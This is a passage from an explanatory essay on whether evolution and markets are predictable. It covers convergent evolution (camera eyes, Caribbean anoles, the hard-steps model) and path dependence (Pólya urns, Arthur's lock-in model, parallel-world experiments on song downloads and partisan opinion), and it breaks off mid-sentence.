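*Life's Solution* argues that very few designs work. According to Test of Faith's summary of the book, *Simon Conway Morris, Life's Solution*, Conway Morris infers from the efficiency of the genetic code that there is probably only one way for life to exist. He then argues that selection repeatedly arrives at the designs that work. Blount and colleagues quote his line that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Those destinations include eyes, brains, tools and culture, so he concludes that something like a human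 will almost inevitably evolve once life has begun. The book's subtitle is *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* because planets where all this can happen may be rare.

Any one of these steps could fail even if the others held. The book's main evidence, a long list of convergences, supports the claim that selection repeatedly produces the same designs. It is weaker support for the last step, because eyes could evolve many times on a planet where no species ever built a telescope.

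In his 2010 paper, Conway Morris adds that the larger steps are also to be expected because much of the machinery existed before it had its present use. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals from each other. Plants contain acetylcholine, a signalling chemical in animal nerves, and the fast-growing tips of bamboo can contain 80 times as much as a rat's brain. Sodium channels, the pores that carry nerve impulses, evolved separately in animals, single-celled protists and bacteria. He therefore sees a nervous system as an assembly of available parts. He accepts that luck produced the citrate trait in Lenski's flasks, but considers it "of only parochial relevance", since most other microbes already had it.

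### Two camera eyes

The eye is the standard example of convergence. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite an estimate that image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times. The most famous match is between the camera eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), in which a single lens focuses an image onto a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. Both groups have an iris that adjusts the light and muscles that turn the eye. Fish and squid also have the same kind of lens, a ball that bends light more strongly at its centre than near its edge. Under water the front surface of the eye hardly bends light, so the lens does nearly all the focusing, and a uniform ball would blur the image. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods, a small worm-like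 animal that lived more than half a billion years ago, probably had no more than a very simple eye.

Vertebrate and octopus eyes differ in ways that reflect their separate origins. In vertebrates the light-sensitive cells point away from the light, and the nerve fibres lie in front of them. The fibres leave through a gap in the retina, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus the cells face the light and the fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain, whereas the octopus retina forms from a fold of skin. The light-sensitive cells are of different types and respond to light with opposite electrical changes. Most of the transparent proteins in the lenses also come from different sources.

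But both lineages inherited opsins, the proteins that detect light, as well as regulatory genes for eyes such as *Pax6*, so the camera design evolved independently from shared parts. A replay that began with the worm would probably produce camera eyes again, but the comparison cannot show whether opsins were likely to evolve. Conway Morris has some evidence on that point from smell. Insects detect smells with proteins that cross the cell membrane seven times, as opsins do, but these proteins have a separate origin.

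### Four islands of lizards

The best natural replay involves a whole community of *Anolis*, small insect-eating lizards. About 140 species live on Caribbean islands, most of them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Ernest Williams, a Harvard zoologist, noticed that each of these four islands had nearly the same set of habitat specialists, and he named them after the part of the vegetation they use. The table combines the descriptions of each type in *Expanding the understanding of local community assembly in adaptive radiations* with the islands listed for it in *Detective Work in the West Indies* (Losos 2007).

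| Type | Usual place | Body | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown-giant | Treetops | Large | All four |
| Trunk-crown | Upper trunk and branches | Slender | All four |
| Trunk-ground | Lower trunk and ground | Stocky, long hind legs | All four |
| Twig | Narrow twigs | Small and long-bodied, very short legs | All four |
| Grass-bush | Grass and shrubs | Small and slender, long tail | All but Jamaica |
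| Trunk | Tree trunks | Small and flattened, short legs | Cuba and Hispaniola only |

Each type could have evolved once and then spread to other islands, or the lizards on each island could have evolved the same types independently. Losos, Jackman and colleagues tested both explanations in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (1998). They compared body measurements from 46 species and confirmed that the same types occur on different islands. They then built a family tree from more than 1,400 positions of mitochondrial DNA. If each type had evolved once, twig lizards from Cuba and Jamaica, for example, would be close relatives. They found that, with two possible exceptions, lizards of the same type on different islands were not closely related.

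Six types that each evolved once would require only five changes from one type to another. The best tree needed at least 17 changes. Trees with 15 or 16 fitted the data about as well, but trees with fewer than 15 fitted significantly worse.

In *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998* (Sridhar, 2020), Losos said that larger DNA datasets had not changed the overall picture. *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, 2013) extended the comparison to whole lizard faunas, using measurements of 100 of the 119 species. Nearly every species had a match on another island, according to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*. A stricter statistical test in *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* (2019) found convergence in five of the six types, all except the trunk type, which is also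 missing from two islands.

Tests of how the lizards move help explain the match. Long-legged anoles run faster and jump farther, which suits life on broad trunks and the ground. Losos and his colleagues expected short-legged twig anoles to be faster on thin rods, but they were not. Twig anoles rarely stumbled on narrow surfaces, though, while the long-legged lizards stumbled in more than three-quarters of their runs. Twig anoles creep along in search of motionless prey, so a sure grip matters more to them than speed.

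The same type of anole has rarely evolved twice on one island. Losos and colleagues found only two cases and suggested that the first lineage to fill a niche keeps others out. Accidental introductions support this. Of 11 anole species that people brought to places without a similar lizard, seven spread widely and none died out. Of 12 brought to places with a similar lizard, none spread widely and two died out. A twig specialist therefore evolves reliably on each island, but which lineage it comes from is contingent.

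According to Losos, Gould did not dispute the result but thought it was too recent and too constrained to test his idea, which concerned the origin of animal body plans. The objection is fair because anoles began colonising the islands only about 40 million years ago, and every lineage started as an anole that already had sticky toe pads and ate insects. In a 2010 review, Losos wrote that such replicated radiations are rare and usually involve close relatives in one region, on islands or in lakes.

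### One niche, two solutions

The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, and the woodpecker both eat grubs that live inside wood. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls out the grub with a long, bristly tongue, while an aye-aye chisels with its front teeth and hooks out the grub with a long, thin finger. Birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted what it had. Blount and colleagues object to calling this convergence because the two animals do the same job by different means. Under a broader description, though, an animal that digs grubs out of wood has evolved twice.

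New Zealand is a larger example. It had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its wildlife came to include kiwis, moas, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that forages on the ground. Blount and colleagues cite it as evidence against the idea that life on another Earth-like planet would look much like life here. A supporter of Conway Morris could answer that moas browsed on plants as deer do, and that giant eagles hunted them as big cats hunt deer. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the coarser one, which groups animals by ecological role, supports predictability.

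### Counting the lineages that did not converge

A more basic weakness of lists of convergences is that they record successes but not the number of attempts. Long sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, three of them in the order that includes cats, dogs and bears. Five successes would be a rate of 50 percent if ten predator lineages faced the conditions that favour such teeth, but 2.5 percent if 200 did. Blount and colleagues note that biologists rarely know the number of attempts.

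Conway Morris's example of frogs shows how easily cases where convergence did not occur can be overlooked. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia have independently evolved similar burrowing, tree-living and stream-living forms, but Asia has no counterpart to Madagascar's brightly coloured poisonous frogs. He replies that the poison frogs of the American tropics match them closely. That shows the design can evolve more than once, but it still did not appear in Asia.

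Blount and colleagues also point out that anyone could compile an equally long list of designs that evolved once, including elephants, chameleons, the platypus and the octopus. The octopus belongs on both lists, because its eye is a classic example of convergence but its body as a whole is unique. Neither list shows how often evolution converges. Measuring that requires choosing lineages by their circumstances before checking what they evolved. The anole study comes close to this. Its four islands and six types make 24 possible combinations, of which 21 occur.

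### Inherited parts and independent cases

Even a known success rate could mislead if the successes were not independent. The philosopher Russell Powell argues that a repeated outcome counts against Gould only if the lineages reached it from separate developmental starting points. If they inherited the same genes and developmental processes, their similarity may reflect that inheritance more than selection. Biologists often call such cases parallel evolution and reserve "convergence" for similarities with independent origins, and Gould made much the same distinction.

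This distinction is hard to apply. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* that populations of one species can reach the same trait through different genes, while distant species can share even the exact mutation. Beach mice and mammoths, for example, have the same change in a protein that affects coat colour. Scossa and colleagues therefore prefer to treat the cases as a spectrum. Powell's objection then becomes a question of how much weight each case deserves. The camera eyes of squid and fish deserve a good deal of weight because the eyes arose separately, but they would deserve more if their opsins had too.

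Outcomes that result from shared inheritance can still be predictable, since a biologist who knows the ancestor may predict its descendants well. But the prediction depends on that ancestor having evolved, so the outcome is contingent in Beatty's second sense. Conway Morris's argument about parts that existed in advance also makes outcomes depend on earlier ones. If early cells already contained most of what a nervous system needs, nerves were likely to evolve once those cells existed, but this leaves open how likely the cells were.

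### When evolution repeats itself

Blount and colleagues see a clear trend in nature, with some exceptions, for close relatives to evolve alike more often than distant ones. Experiments show the same trend. Relatives tend to use their surroundings in similar ways, and they share genes and development. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) describes a survey in which repeated adaptations relied on the same genes less often when the common ancestor was more distant in time.

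Closely related species usually live in similar ways, so it is hard to tell which of the two, relatedness or way of life, affects convergence. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, separated them by studying small livebearing fish. Ten lineages, spanning 40 million years of evolution, have colonised springs full of hydrogen sulphide, a poison that stops cells from using oxygen. Close relatives did not live in more similar springs than distant ones. The researchers measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the fishes' gills and compared all 45 pairs of lineages, using relatives from ordinary water as a baseline.

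The number of genes whose activity had shifted convergently ranged from none to 412, depending on the pair. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate shared more shifts. Close relatives did not clearly share more than distant ones, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Tobler and colleagues suggest that relatedness mattered little because the poison attacks a process that nearly all animals inherited, and the pathway for breaking it down is just as old, so even distant relatives began with the same few ways to cope. Ancestry might matter more in other tissues. Three species that live in one spring have similar gene activity but few matching changes in their DNA, so convergence is again stronger in gene activity than in DNA sequence.

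In plants, the number of available solutions affects how often a trait evolves. C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and saves water, has evolved at least 61 times, according to Scossa and colleagues. They expect a chemical to evolve repeatedly if it has a simple structure and several uses, and if plants can make it in a few steps from substances that all plants contain. Caffeine fits this description and occurs in scattered branches of the flowering plants, whereas the cancer drugs paclitaxel and vinblastine come from long, complicated pathways that only a few plants have. Complex traits can still evolve repeatedly, since C4 photosynthesis requires changes to both the anatomy and the chemistry of the leaf. It probably recurs because ordinary plants already have the enzymes and each partial change can help.

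### Innovations that seem to have happened once

Some of the most important innovations appear to have a single origin. All living things descend from one common ancestor, and so do all organisms whose cells have a nucleus. If life and cells with a nucleus each arose only once in billions of years, they may have been very unlikely. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that many such events only look unique because the other instances died out. According to Mills and colleagues, he found that innovations with a single known origin were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from the Precambrian, more than 540 million years ago. He also studied more recent innovations that arose several times, such as a spike on the shell that predatory snails use to attack prey. Of the groups that independently evolved such an innovation and left fossils, 50 to 75 percent had five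 species or fewer, and groups that small can easily disappear.

Suppose an innovation evolves four times and each lineage has a 30 percent chance of surviving to the present. If at least one survives, there is about a 54 percent chance that only one does, so the innovation would look unique more often than not. The living amoeba *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its photosynthetic bodies from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants and algae had done the same. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

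Vermeij's pattern has other possible explanations. Old innovations might have been harder to evolve, or the first lineage to succeed might have shut out the rest, as the anoles seem to do within an island. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) argues for the second explanation in the case of phototrophy, the ability to live on light. Phototrophy evolved twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a different pigment, retinal. In models, one system uses light more efficiently and the other gets more energy from a given amount of protein, so together they leave little room for a third. On this account, phototrophy rarely evolved because the first two systems hindered later ones, and its rarity is poor evidence that it was hard to evolve. The models don't show that it was easy to evolve either, because they describe what happens after the first success.

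### Was human intelligence to be expected?

Whether evolution predictably produces intelligence depends partly on what counts as intelligence. Mills and colleagues note that crows and octopuses use tools, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny worm. Intelligence has evolved several times if it means flexible problem-solving. Some researchers who look for extraterrestrial life instead define it as the ability to build radio telescopes, which only humans have. Conway Morris's evidence, including the abilities of crows and their relatives, mostly concerns the broad definition, while "something very like a human" is much narrower.

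The success of modern humans may also have kept us from seeing whether other species would have become as successful. Several closely related human species once lived at the same time, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. But those species shared a recent common ancestor, so even if two of them had succeeded, we would learn little about more distantly related lineages. No technological species evolved in Australia, Madagascar or New Zealand, which were isolated for tens of millions of years.

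Humans also can't treat their own existence as evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve. Even if only one habitable planet in a billion produced observers, every observer would live on one of those planets. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to draw evidence from the timing instead. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of some 10 billion years, and Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be similar to the Sun's lifetime. He argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans should find themselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few observers who exist must have evolved before their star died, and most would appear fairly late in its life.

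Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", which are essential but each unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing one step is roughly proportional to the time allowed, t, so the chance of completing n steps in order is proportional to tⁿ. On planets that complete them all in time, the last step happens on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. That is halfway for one step and two-thirds for two, which is why Carter settled on one or two. Later models suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable much sooner than he assumed, in about 1 to 1.9 billion years. Humans would then have appeared 70 to 80 percent of the way through the available time, which fits roughly two to four steps.

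The most popular candidates for Carter's improbable steps are the origins of life, of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, of cells with a nucleus, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened once. The gaps between them are fairly even, as the model predicts, and average 0.84 billion years. If the steps were as improbable as Carter thought, Conway Morris would be wrong that the major transitions were close to inevitable.

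Mills and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps. They reject Carter's assumption that nothing could have delayed humans. The early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells, animals or people until its surface had changed, partly through the activity of earlier life. Each step might then have been likely once its conditions existed, and humans would be late because the planet took so long to become habitable for them. Each step could look unique because rival lineages went extinct or because the first successful one outcompeted the others. Life may also have destroyed the conditions a step needed to happen again, as when oxygen from photosynthesis removed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

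Their account and Carter's both fit the dates, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model or to have shown that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Knowing whether each innovation appeared soon after conditions allowed it could distinguish the two accounts, but the dates are uncertain. The oldest fossils of cells with a nucleus, for example, may be hundreds of millions of years older or younger than the common ancestor of all such cells alive today. Evidence from beyond Earth would help more. If life turned out to have begun independently on Mars, its origin almost certainly would not be a hard step, and life would be more common in the universe than Conway Morris supposes.

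## How early chance events decide a market: urn models and experiments

The first anole lineage to fill a niche on an island seems to keep later ones out, and something similar can happen in markets. Many products become more attractive as more people adopt them, because their makers learn to improve them or because people benefit when others use the same product. Economists call this increasing returns. When two such products compete, a small early lead can grow into a large one, so a different product might win if the first customers arrived in a different order.

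The economist Alfred Marshall noticed the difficulty in 1890. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, he speculated that a market of this kind would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but this does not tell us which firm that will be. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur treated the start as a matter of chance and worked out how much chance could help a product. The simplest version of the idea uses coloured balls.

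### The basic urn

An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this. The mathematician George Pólya introduced the model partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. When the model is applied to a market, the balls represent customers and the colours represent products, and each new customer chooses the same product as an earlier customer picked at random.

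The chance of drawing red, red and then white is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of red, white and then red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order doesn't affect the probability, because the denominators always run 2, 3, 4 and so on, while the numerators count up separately for each colour. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds therefore has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the total probability of k reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After ten draws, for example, drawing no reds is as likely as drawing five. As the draws continue, the red share approaches a final value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

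In *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Pemantle (2007) remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that the red share settles on a random number. The share settles because each new ball matters less than the last. The first draw moves it from one half to either two-thirds or one-third, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

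Suppose eight of the first ten draws are red, so that the urn holds nine red balls and three white ones. The final share of red then follows a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3. Its mean is 9/12, or 0.75, and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 13, so its standard deviation is 0.12. The standard deviation was 0.29 before the first draw, so ten draws have cut it by more than half. Red will keep its majority in about 97 percent of the possible continuations. In Beatty's terms, the final share is unpredictable from the start but depends causally on the first few draws.

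The final share also depends on how many balls the urn holds at the start. If it begins with a hundred balls of each colour, the final share has a standard deviation of only 0.035 around one half. Under the same copying rule, products that already have many users will roughly keep their shares, while the shares of two new products could end up almost anywhere.

Pemantle also describes a theorem showing that if the share of red settles at 0.75, the record of draws looks exactly like tosses of a coin that lands red three times in four. A historian with sales records from only one market therefore could not tell whether three-quarters of customers preferred red all along or red merely had a lucky start. A rerun would distinguish the two explanations, because the coin would give about 75 percent red again, while the urn would probably give a different share.

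### When the next choice depends on the share

Real buyers need not choose products in exact proportion to their market shares. Arthur and two mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, studied urns in which the next adopter chooses product A with probability f(x), where x is A's current share and f can be almost any function. After n adoptions, the next one changes A's share by (f(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average. The share therefore tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and fall where it is smaller, and it can settle only at a fixed point, where f(x) = x.

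Whether the share settles at a fixed point depends on the slope of f there. Suppose chance pushes the share slightly above the fixed point. If the slope is below 1, f(x) is less than x, and later adopters tend to bring the share back. If the slope is above 1, f(x) is greater than x, and the deviation grows. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) gives a modern statement of the result that, for a smooth f, the share is certain to converge to a fixed point where the slope is at most 1. In Pólya's urn, f(x) equals x everywhere, so every share is a fixed point with a slope of 1, and the share can settle anywhere.

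Suppose instead that each buyer asks three earlier adopters and follows the majority. If a share x of earlier adopters own A, the chance that most of the three own it is f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which has fixed points at 0, one half and 1. The slope of f is 1.5 at one half, which makes that point unstable, and 0 at the other two, which makes them stable. Every run therefore ends with one product holding nearly the whole market.

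Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, add buyers who sometimes go against the majority of their sample. If buyers follow the majority in a sample of three 90 percent of the time, the stable shares are about 15 and 85 percent. Which product ends up well ahead is unpredictable, but the other survives. If buyers follow the majority only 80 percent of the time, the urn function's slope at one half falls to 0.9 and every run ends in an even split. Dosi and colleagues put the dividing line at 50 percent, but for samples of three the slope at one half exceeds 1 only when buyers follow the majority more than five times in six.

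A product can also be better than its rival and still lose. Suppose the odds of choosing A rather than B are twice the square of the ratio of their shares, so that two-thirds of buyers would choose A if the shares were equal. The unstable fixed point is where A has one-third of the market. A usually wins, but if its share falls well below a third early on by chance, it will probably end up with almost none of the market.

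These results describe the very long run, which can be longer than any real market lasts. In one urn that Pemantle discusses, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. That single ball guarantees an even split in the long run, but the average gap from an even split halves only each time the number of draws grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, so in practice the early draws would decide the shares permanently.

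### Arthur's two kinds of buyer

Urn models do not explain why buyers follow one another. Arthur offered an explanation in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals turned the paper down over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It became one of the best-known papers on the subject.

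In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, and each must choose immediately. Type R buyers naturally prefer A, and type S buyers prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful with every adoption. In the example below, the initial preference is worth 2 units, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value.

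| Buyer | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) | 0.1 × (adopters of B) |
| S | 0.1 × (adopters of A) | 2 + 0.1 × (adopters of B) |

At first, every R buyer chooses A and every S buyer chooses B. If the two types are equally common and arrive in random order, A's lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a running score of coin tosses. If indifferent buyers keep their original preference, an S buyer chooses A once 0.1 times A's lead is more than 2, which first happens at a lead of 21. From then on, every buyer chooses A. In the same way, R buyers choose B once B leads by 21. Arthur calls this lock-in, because newcomers keep choosing the leader even if they would have preferred the other technology at the start.

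The lead is therefore a random walk between two barriers, at +21 and −21. Let P(x) be the chance that A wins when its lead is x. The next buyer is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, so P(x) is the average of P(x − 1) and P(x + 1), which makes P a straight line. P is 0 at −21 and 1 at +21, so P(x) = (x + 21)/42. A wins half the time from a level start and 57 percent of the time with a head start of three adopters. Similar reasoning gives the average time to lock-in as (21 − x)(21 + x), which is 441 adoptions from a level start.

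The same buyers can produce either result, depending on the order in which they arrive. Suppose there are 21 buyers of each type. If the R buyers all come first, A reaches its barrier and the S buyers then choose A as well. If the S buyers come first, all 42 choose B. If the types alternate, the market ends evenly divided. This is path dependence, which Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, distinguishes from sensitivity to initial conditions. Here every run starts with no adopters, and the runs diverge because of the order of arrival.

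Arthur calls the events that settle the order "historical small events", meaning events that an observer of the market does not know about. He did not claim that they are random in any deeper sense. An observer who knew exactly when each machine would wear out could work out the winner in advance. Like Bouterse's determinist, Arthur only has to assume that the description of the starting point leaves out some details.

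He drew four conclusions about markets with increasing returns. Even with full knowledge of preferences and technologies, one cannot predict the winner, and chance events do not average out. Small taxes or subsidies may not reverse the result, and the winner may be the worse technology.

In the example, the effect of a subsidy depends on its timing. If a government makes B worth 0.5 more to every buyer from the start, A needs a lead of 26 to win and B needs 16, so B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent. Once A leads by 121, the same subsidy has no effect, because even an S buyer would need a subsidy of more than 10 to choose B.

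The fourth conclusion does not depend on luck. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each adopter, and B is worth 9 plus 0.3 for each adopter. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so everyone chooses A in every rerun. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next buyer, whereas B would have been worth 39 if the first hundred had chosen it. The market is stuck with the worse technology, although the outcome was not contingent. An inferior product's success is therefore not, by itself, evidence that history could easily have gone the other way.

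### Unequal options

So far the two types of buyer have been equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the model as a gambling problem and covers the case where they are not. If a fraction p of buyers are type R and q = 1 − p are type S, A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (1 − (q/p)^(x + 21))/(1 − (q/p)^42). The table applies this formula to the same example.

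| Buyers who naturally prefer A | A's chance from a level start | A's chance with a head start of 3 | Average adoptions to lock-in from a level start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 441 |
| 51% | 70% | 76% | 417 |
| 52% | 84% | 88% | 360 |
| 55% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 204 |

If 55 percent of buyers favor A, it is nearly certain to win, because its small advantage adds up with each new buyer while the luck mostly cancels out. In that market, giving B a head start of three adopters lowers A's chance of winning only from 98.5 to about 97.3 percent, compared with a drop of seven percentage points in the balanced market. B would need a head start of about 18, most of the way to its barrier, to have an even chance.

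In this model, the strength of buyers' preferences matters less than the number of buyers of each type. If the two types are equally common but R buyers prefer A by 3 units instead of 2, B needs a lead of 31 to win them over. A's chance of taking the market rises only to 31/52, or about 60 percent.

Feedback therefore makes the outcome sensitive to chance only when the options are nearly balanced, and how near they must be depends on the strength of the feedback. If each adopter added a whole unit of benefit instead of 0.1, a lead of three would be enough for lock-in. The market would settle after few buyers, and the option preferred by 55 percent of buyers would win only about 65 percent of the time. Judging whether a particular technology won by accident requires knowing both how evenly matched the rivals were and how quickly an early lead swayed later buyers.

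### Markets that escape lock-in

In some markets success makes a product less attractive. Good sites for hydroelectric dams run out, so each extra dam costs more and other sources of power keep a share of the market. If each adoption in the example lowered the benefit by 0.1, R buyers would choose B once A led by 21, and the lead would shrink. The gap could never exceed 21, so after 10,000 adoptions the shares would be within about a tenth of a percentage point of an even split, whatever order the buyers arrived in. Even if adoptions had no effect on the benefit, the typical gap would be only about 100, which puts each share about half a percentage point from even.

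Benefits can also rise for a while and then level off, as when engineers have learned most of what they can about a design. Arthur noted that both technologies may then survive. Suppose each technology in the example stops improving after its hundredth adopter. Lock-in then has to happen within the first 179 adoptions, and it does in only about a quarter of runs. In the rest, both technologies reach their full benefit, and buyers then follow their own tastes.

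Some of the benefit may come from compatibility with other users, which a converter can supply. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of track gauges, which are more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. Equipment that lets trains run on both gauges weakens that advantage. Economists call such links between standards gateways. If a gateway gave users of each technology half as much benefit from the other's adopters as from their own, the lead needed for lock-in would rise from 21 to 41 and the average wait from 441 adoptions to 1,681. A perfect gateway would remove the lock-in barriers.

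Expectations can make early chance events matter more or less. Arthur's buyers care only about past adoptions, but someone choosing a standard also cares about who will use it later. Buyers who take a small lead as a sign of eventual victory may abandon their favourite well before the lead reaches 21. Arthur found that rational expectations can make lock-in worse, and he suggested that expectations could be self-fulfilling even with very little basis. But if everyone expects A to win for a reason unrelated to its early sales, such as the backing of a large company, A will win regardless of who buys first. A historian would then have to ask whether that expectation could easily have been different.

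Buyers in the model also cannot act together. In the case where B starts at 9 and improves faster than A, twelve buyers who all agreed to choose B would do better on average than if all had chosen A, although the first five would lose by it. Someone would have to compensate those five, and Arthur considered giving early adopters a limited right to payment from later users. An owner could compensate them by selling cheaply at first, but Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. A government can sometimes move everyone at once. Arthur illustrated lock-in with the side of the road people drive on, which no single driver can safely change, but Sweden switched from left to right overnight in 1967.

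Finally, new options may appear over time. In *The arrival of the new*, Luigi Marengo and Zeppini object that the usual urn models include all the competitors from the start. They begin with an urn in which drawing a special black ball adds a ball of a new colour. With a single black ball, new colours become rarer as the urn fills up, and the early colours dominate. They then add another black ball whenever a new colour turns out to be better than average. In these simulations, innovation continues and successful newcomers eventually displace the leaders. An early accident may therefore decide which product leads at first, but not how long it leads.

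### Songs in parallel worlds

Real markets run only once, so we cannot tell from them how much of a winner's success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating eight markets at once. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands, and they recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and then download it.

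The website randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their choices to measure each song's appeal. It randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song in every world began with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second, the worlds listed them from most to least downloaded.

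Each world in the first version produced only about 17 downloads per song, so two worlds would have differed somewhat even if nobody had paid attention to the counts. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did in both versions, and the gap was larger in the second. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Participants in the second version were 74 percent female, compared with 36 percent in the first, so the ranked list may not fully explain the stronger effect.

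The most appealing songs still rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Similarly, in the table of unequal buyers, luck could decide a close contest but seldom a lopsided one.

Two years later, Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 people, they inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed it to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the inverted ranking as a whole did not last.

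Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, doubts that such accidents usually last. He reanalysed six earlier experiments, including both of these, in which researchers had made an inferior option look popular. He argues that an inferior option can stay ahead only if people choose it at least as often as its past share, which is the condition f(x) ≥ x from the urn models. The influence was not that strong in any of the experiments. In the song markets, popularity had largely moved back towards appeal and was still doing so when the experiments ended.

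In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another. They repeated a wrong answer 37 percent of the time when everyone before them had given it, but only 9 percent of the time when one person had given the right answer. People were influenced by others, but an error that 37 percent of newcomers repeat cannot remain the majority view. Van de Rijt ran a new experiment with more people in each trial, and the better option eventually took a stable lead every time.

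His worked example shows why influence can be strong without causing lock-in. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose an option if left alone, and each newcomer's probability of choosing it is halfway between 15 percent and its current share, x. The urn function is then f(x) = (0.15 + x)/2, which has a single fixed point at 15 percent, with a slope of one half, so every run converges to 15 percent. The same holds if people give any fixed weight below 100 percent to the current share and the rest to their own taste.

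The return can be slow, however. With a weight of one half, the gap between popularity and appeal halves each time the number of choices grows fourfold, but with a weight of 90 percent, the number must grow a thousandfold. Salganik and colleagues judged that more visitors would probably not have changed their results much, because the differences between worlds had become fairly stable. Over a few hundred visitors, though, a slow correction would look much the same as stable differences, so their observation is compatible with a slow return. If a song is in fashion for only a few months, a correction that takes years may come too late to matter.

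Lock-in requires people to respond more strongly to which option is ahead. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports that even a slight majority can change people's choices considerably. Suppose that 45 percent of people would choose the worse of two items without social influence. If a slight lead adds ten percentage points to that share, 55 percent choose the item and it stays ahead. If the lead adds only three, 48 percent choose it and it falls behind. The study found lock-in when the effect of a slight majority was greater than the difference in quality, and self-correction when it was smaller.

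The way a market displays information can also change the result. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues) reports an experiment in which letting people see one another's choices did not automatically make the market unpredictable.

### Opinions in parallel worlds

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, used parallel worlds to test whether American political parties might have ended up on each other's side of an issue. They recruited 4,581 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments. In each experiment they divided the participants among ten worlds and asked whether they agreed with 20 statements on subjects that had not yet become party issues, such as robot lawyers and banning cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds participants could see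 which party had been more likely to agree so far, and in the other two they could not.

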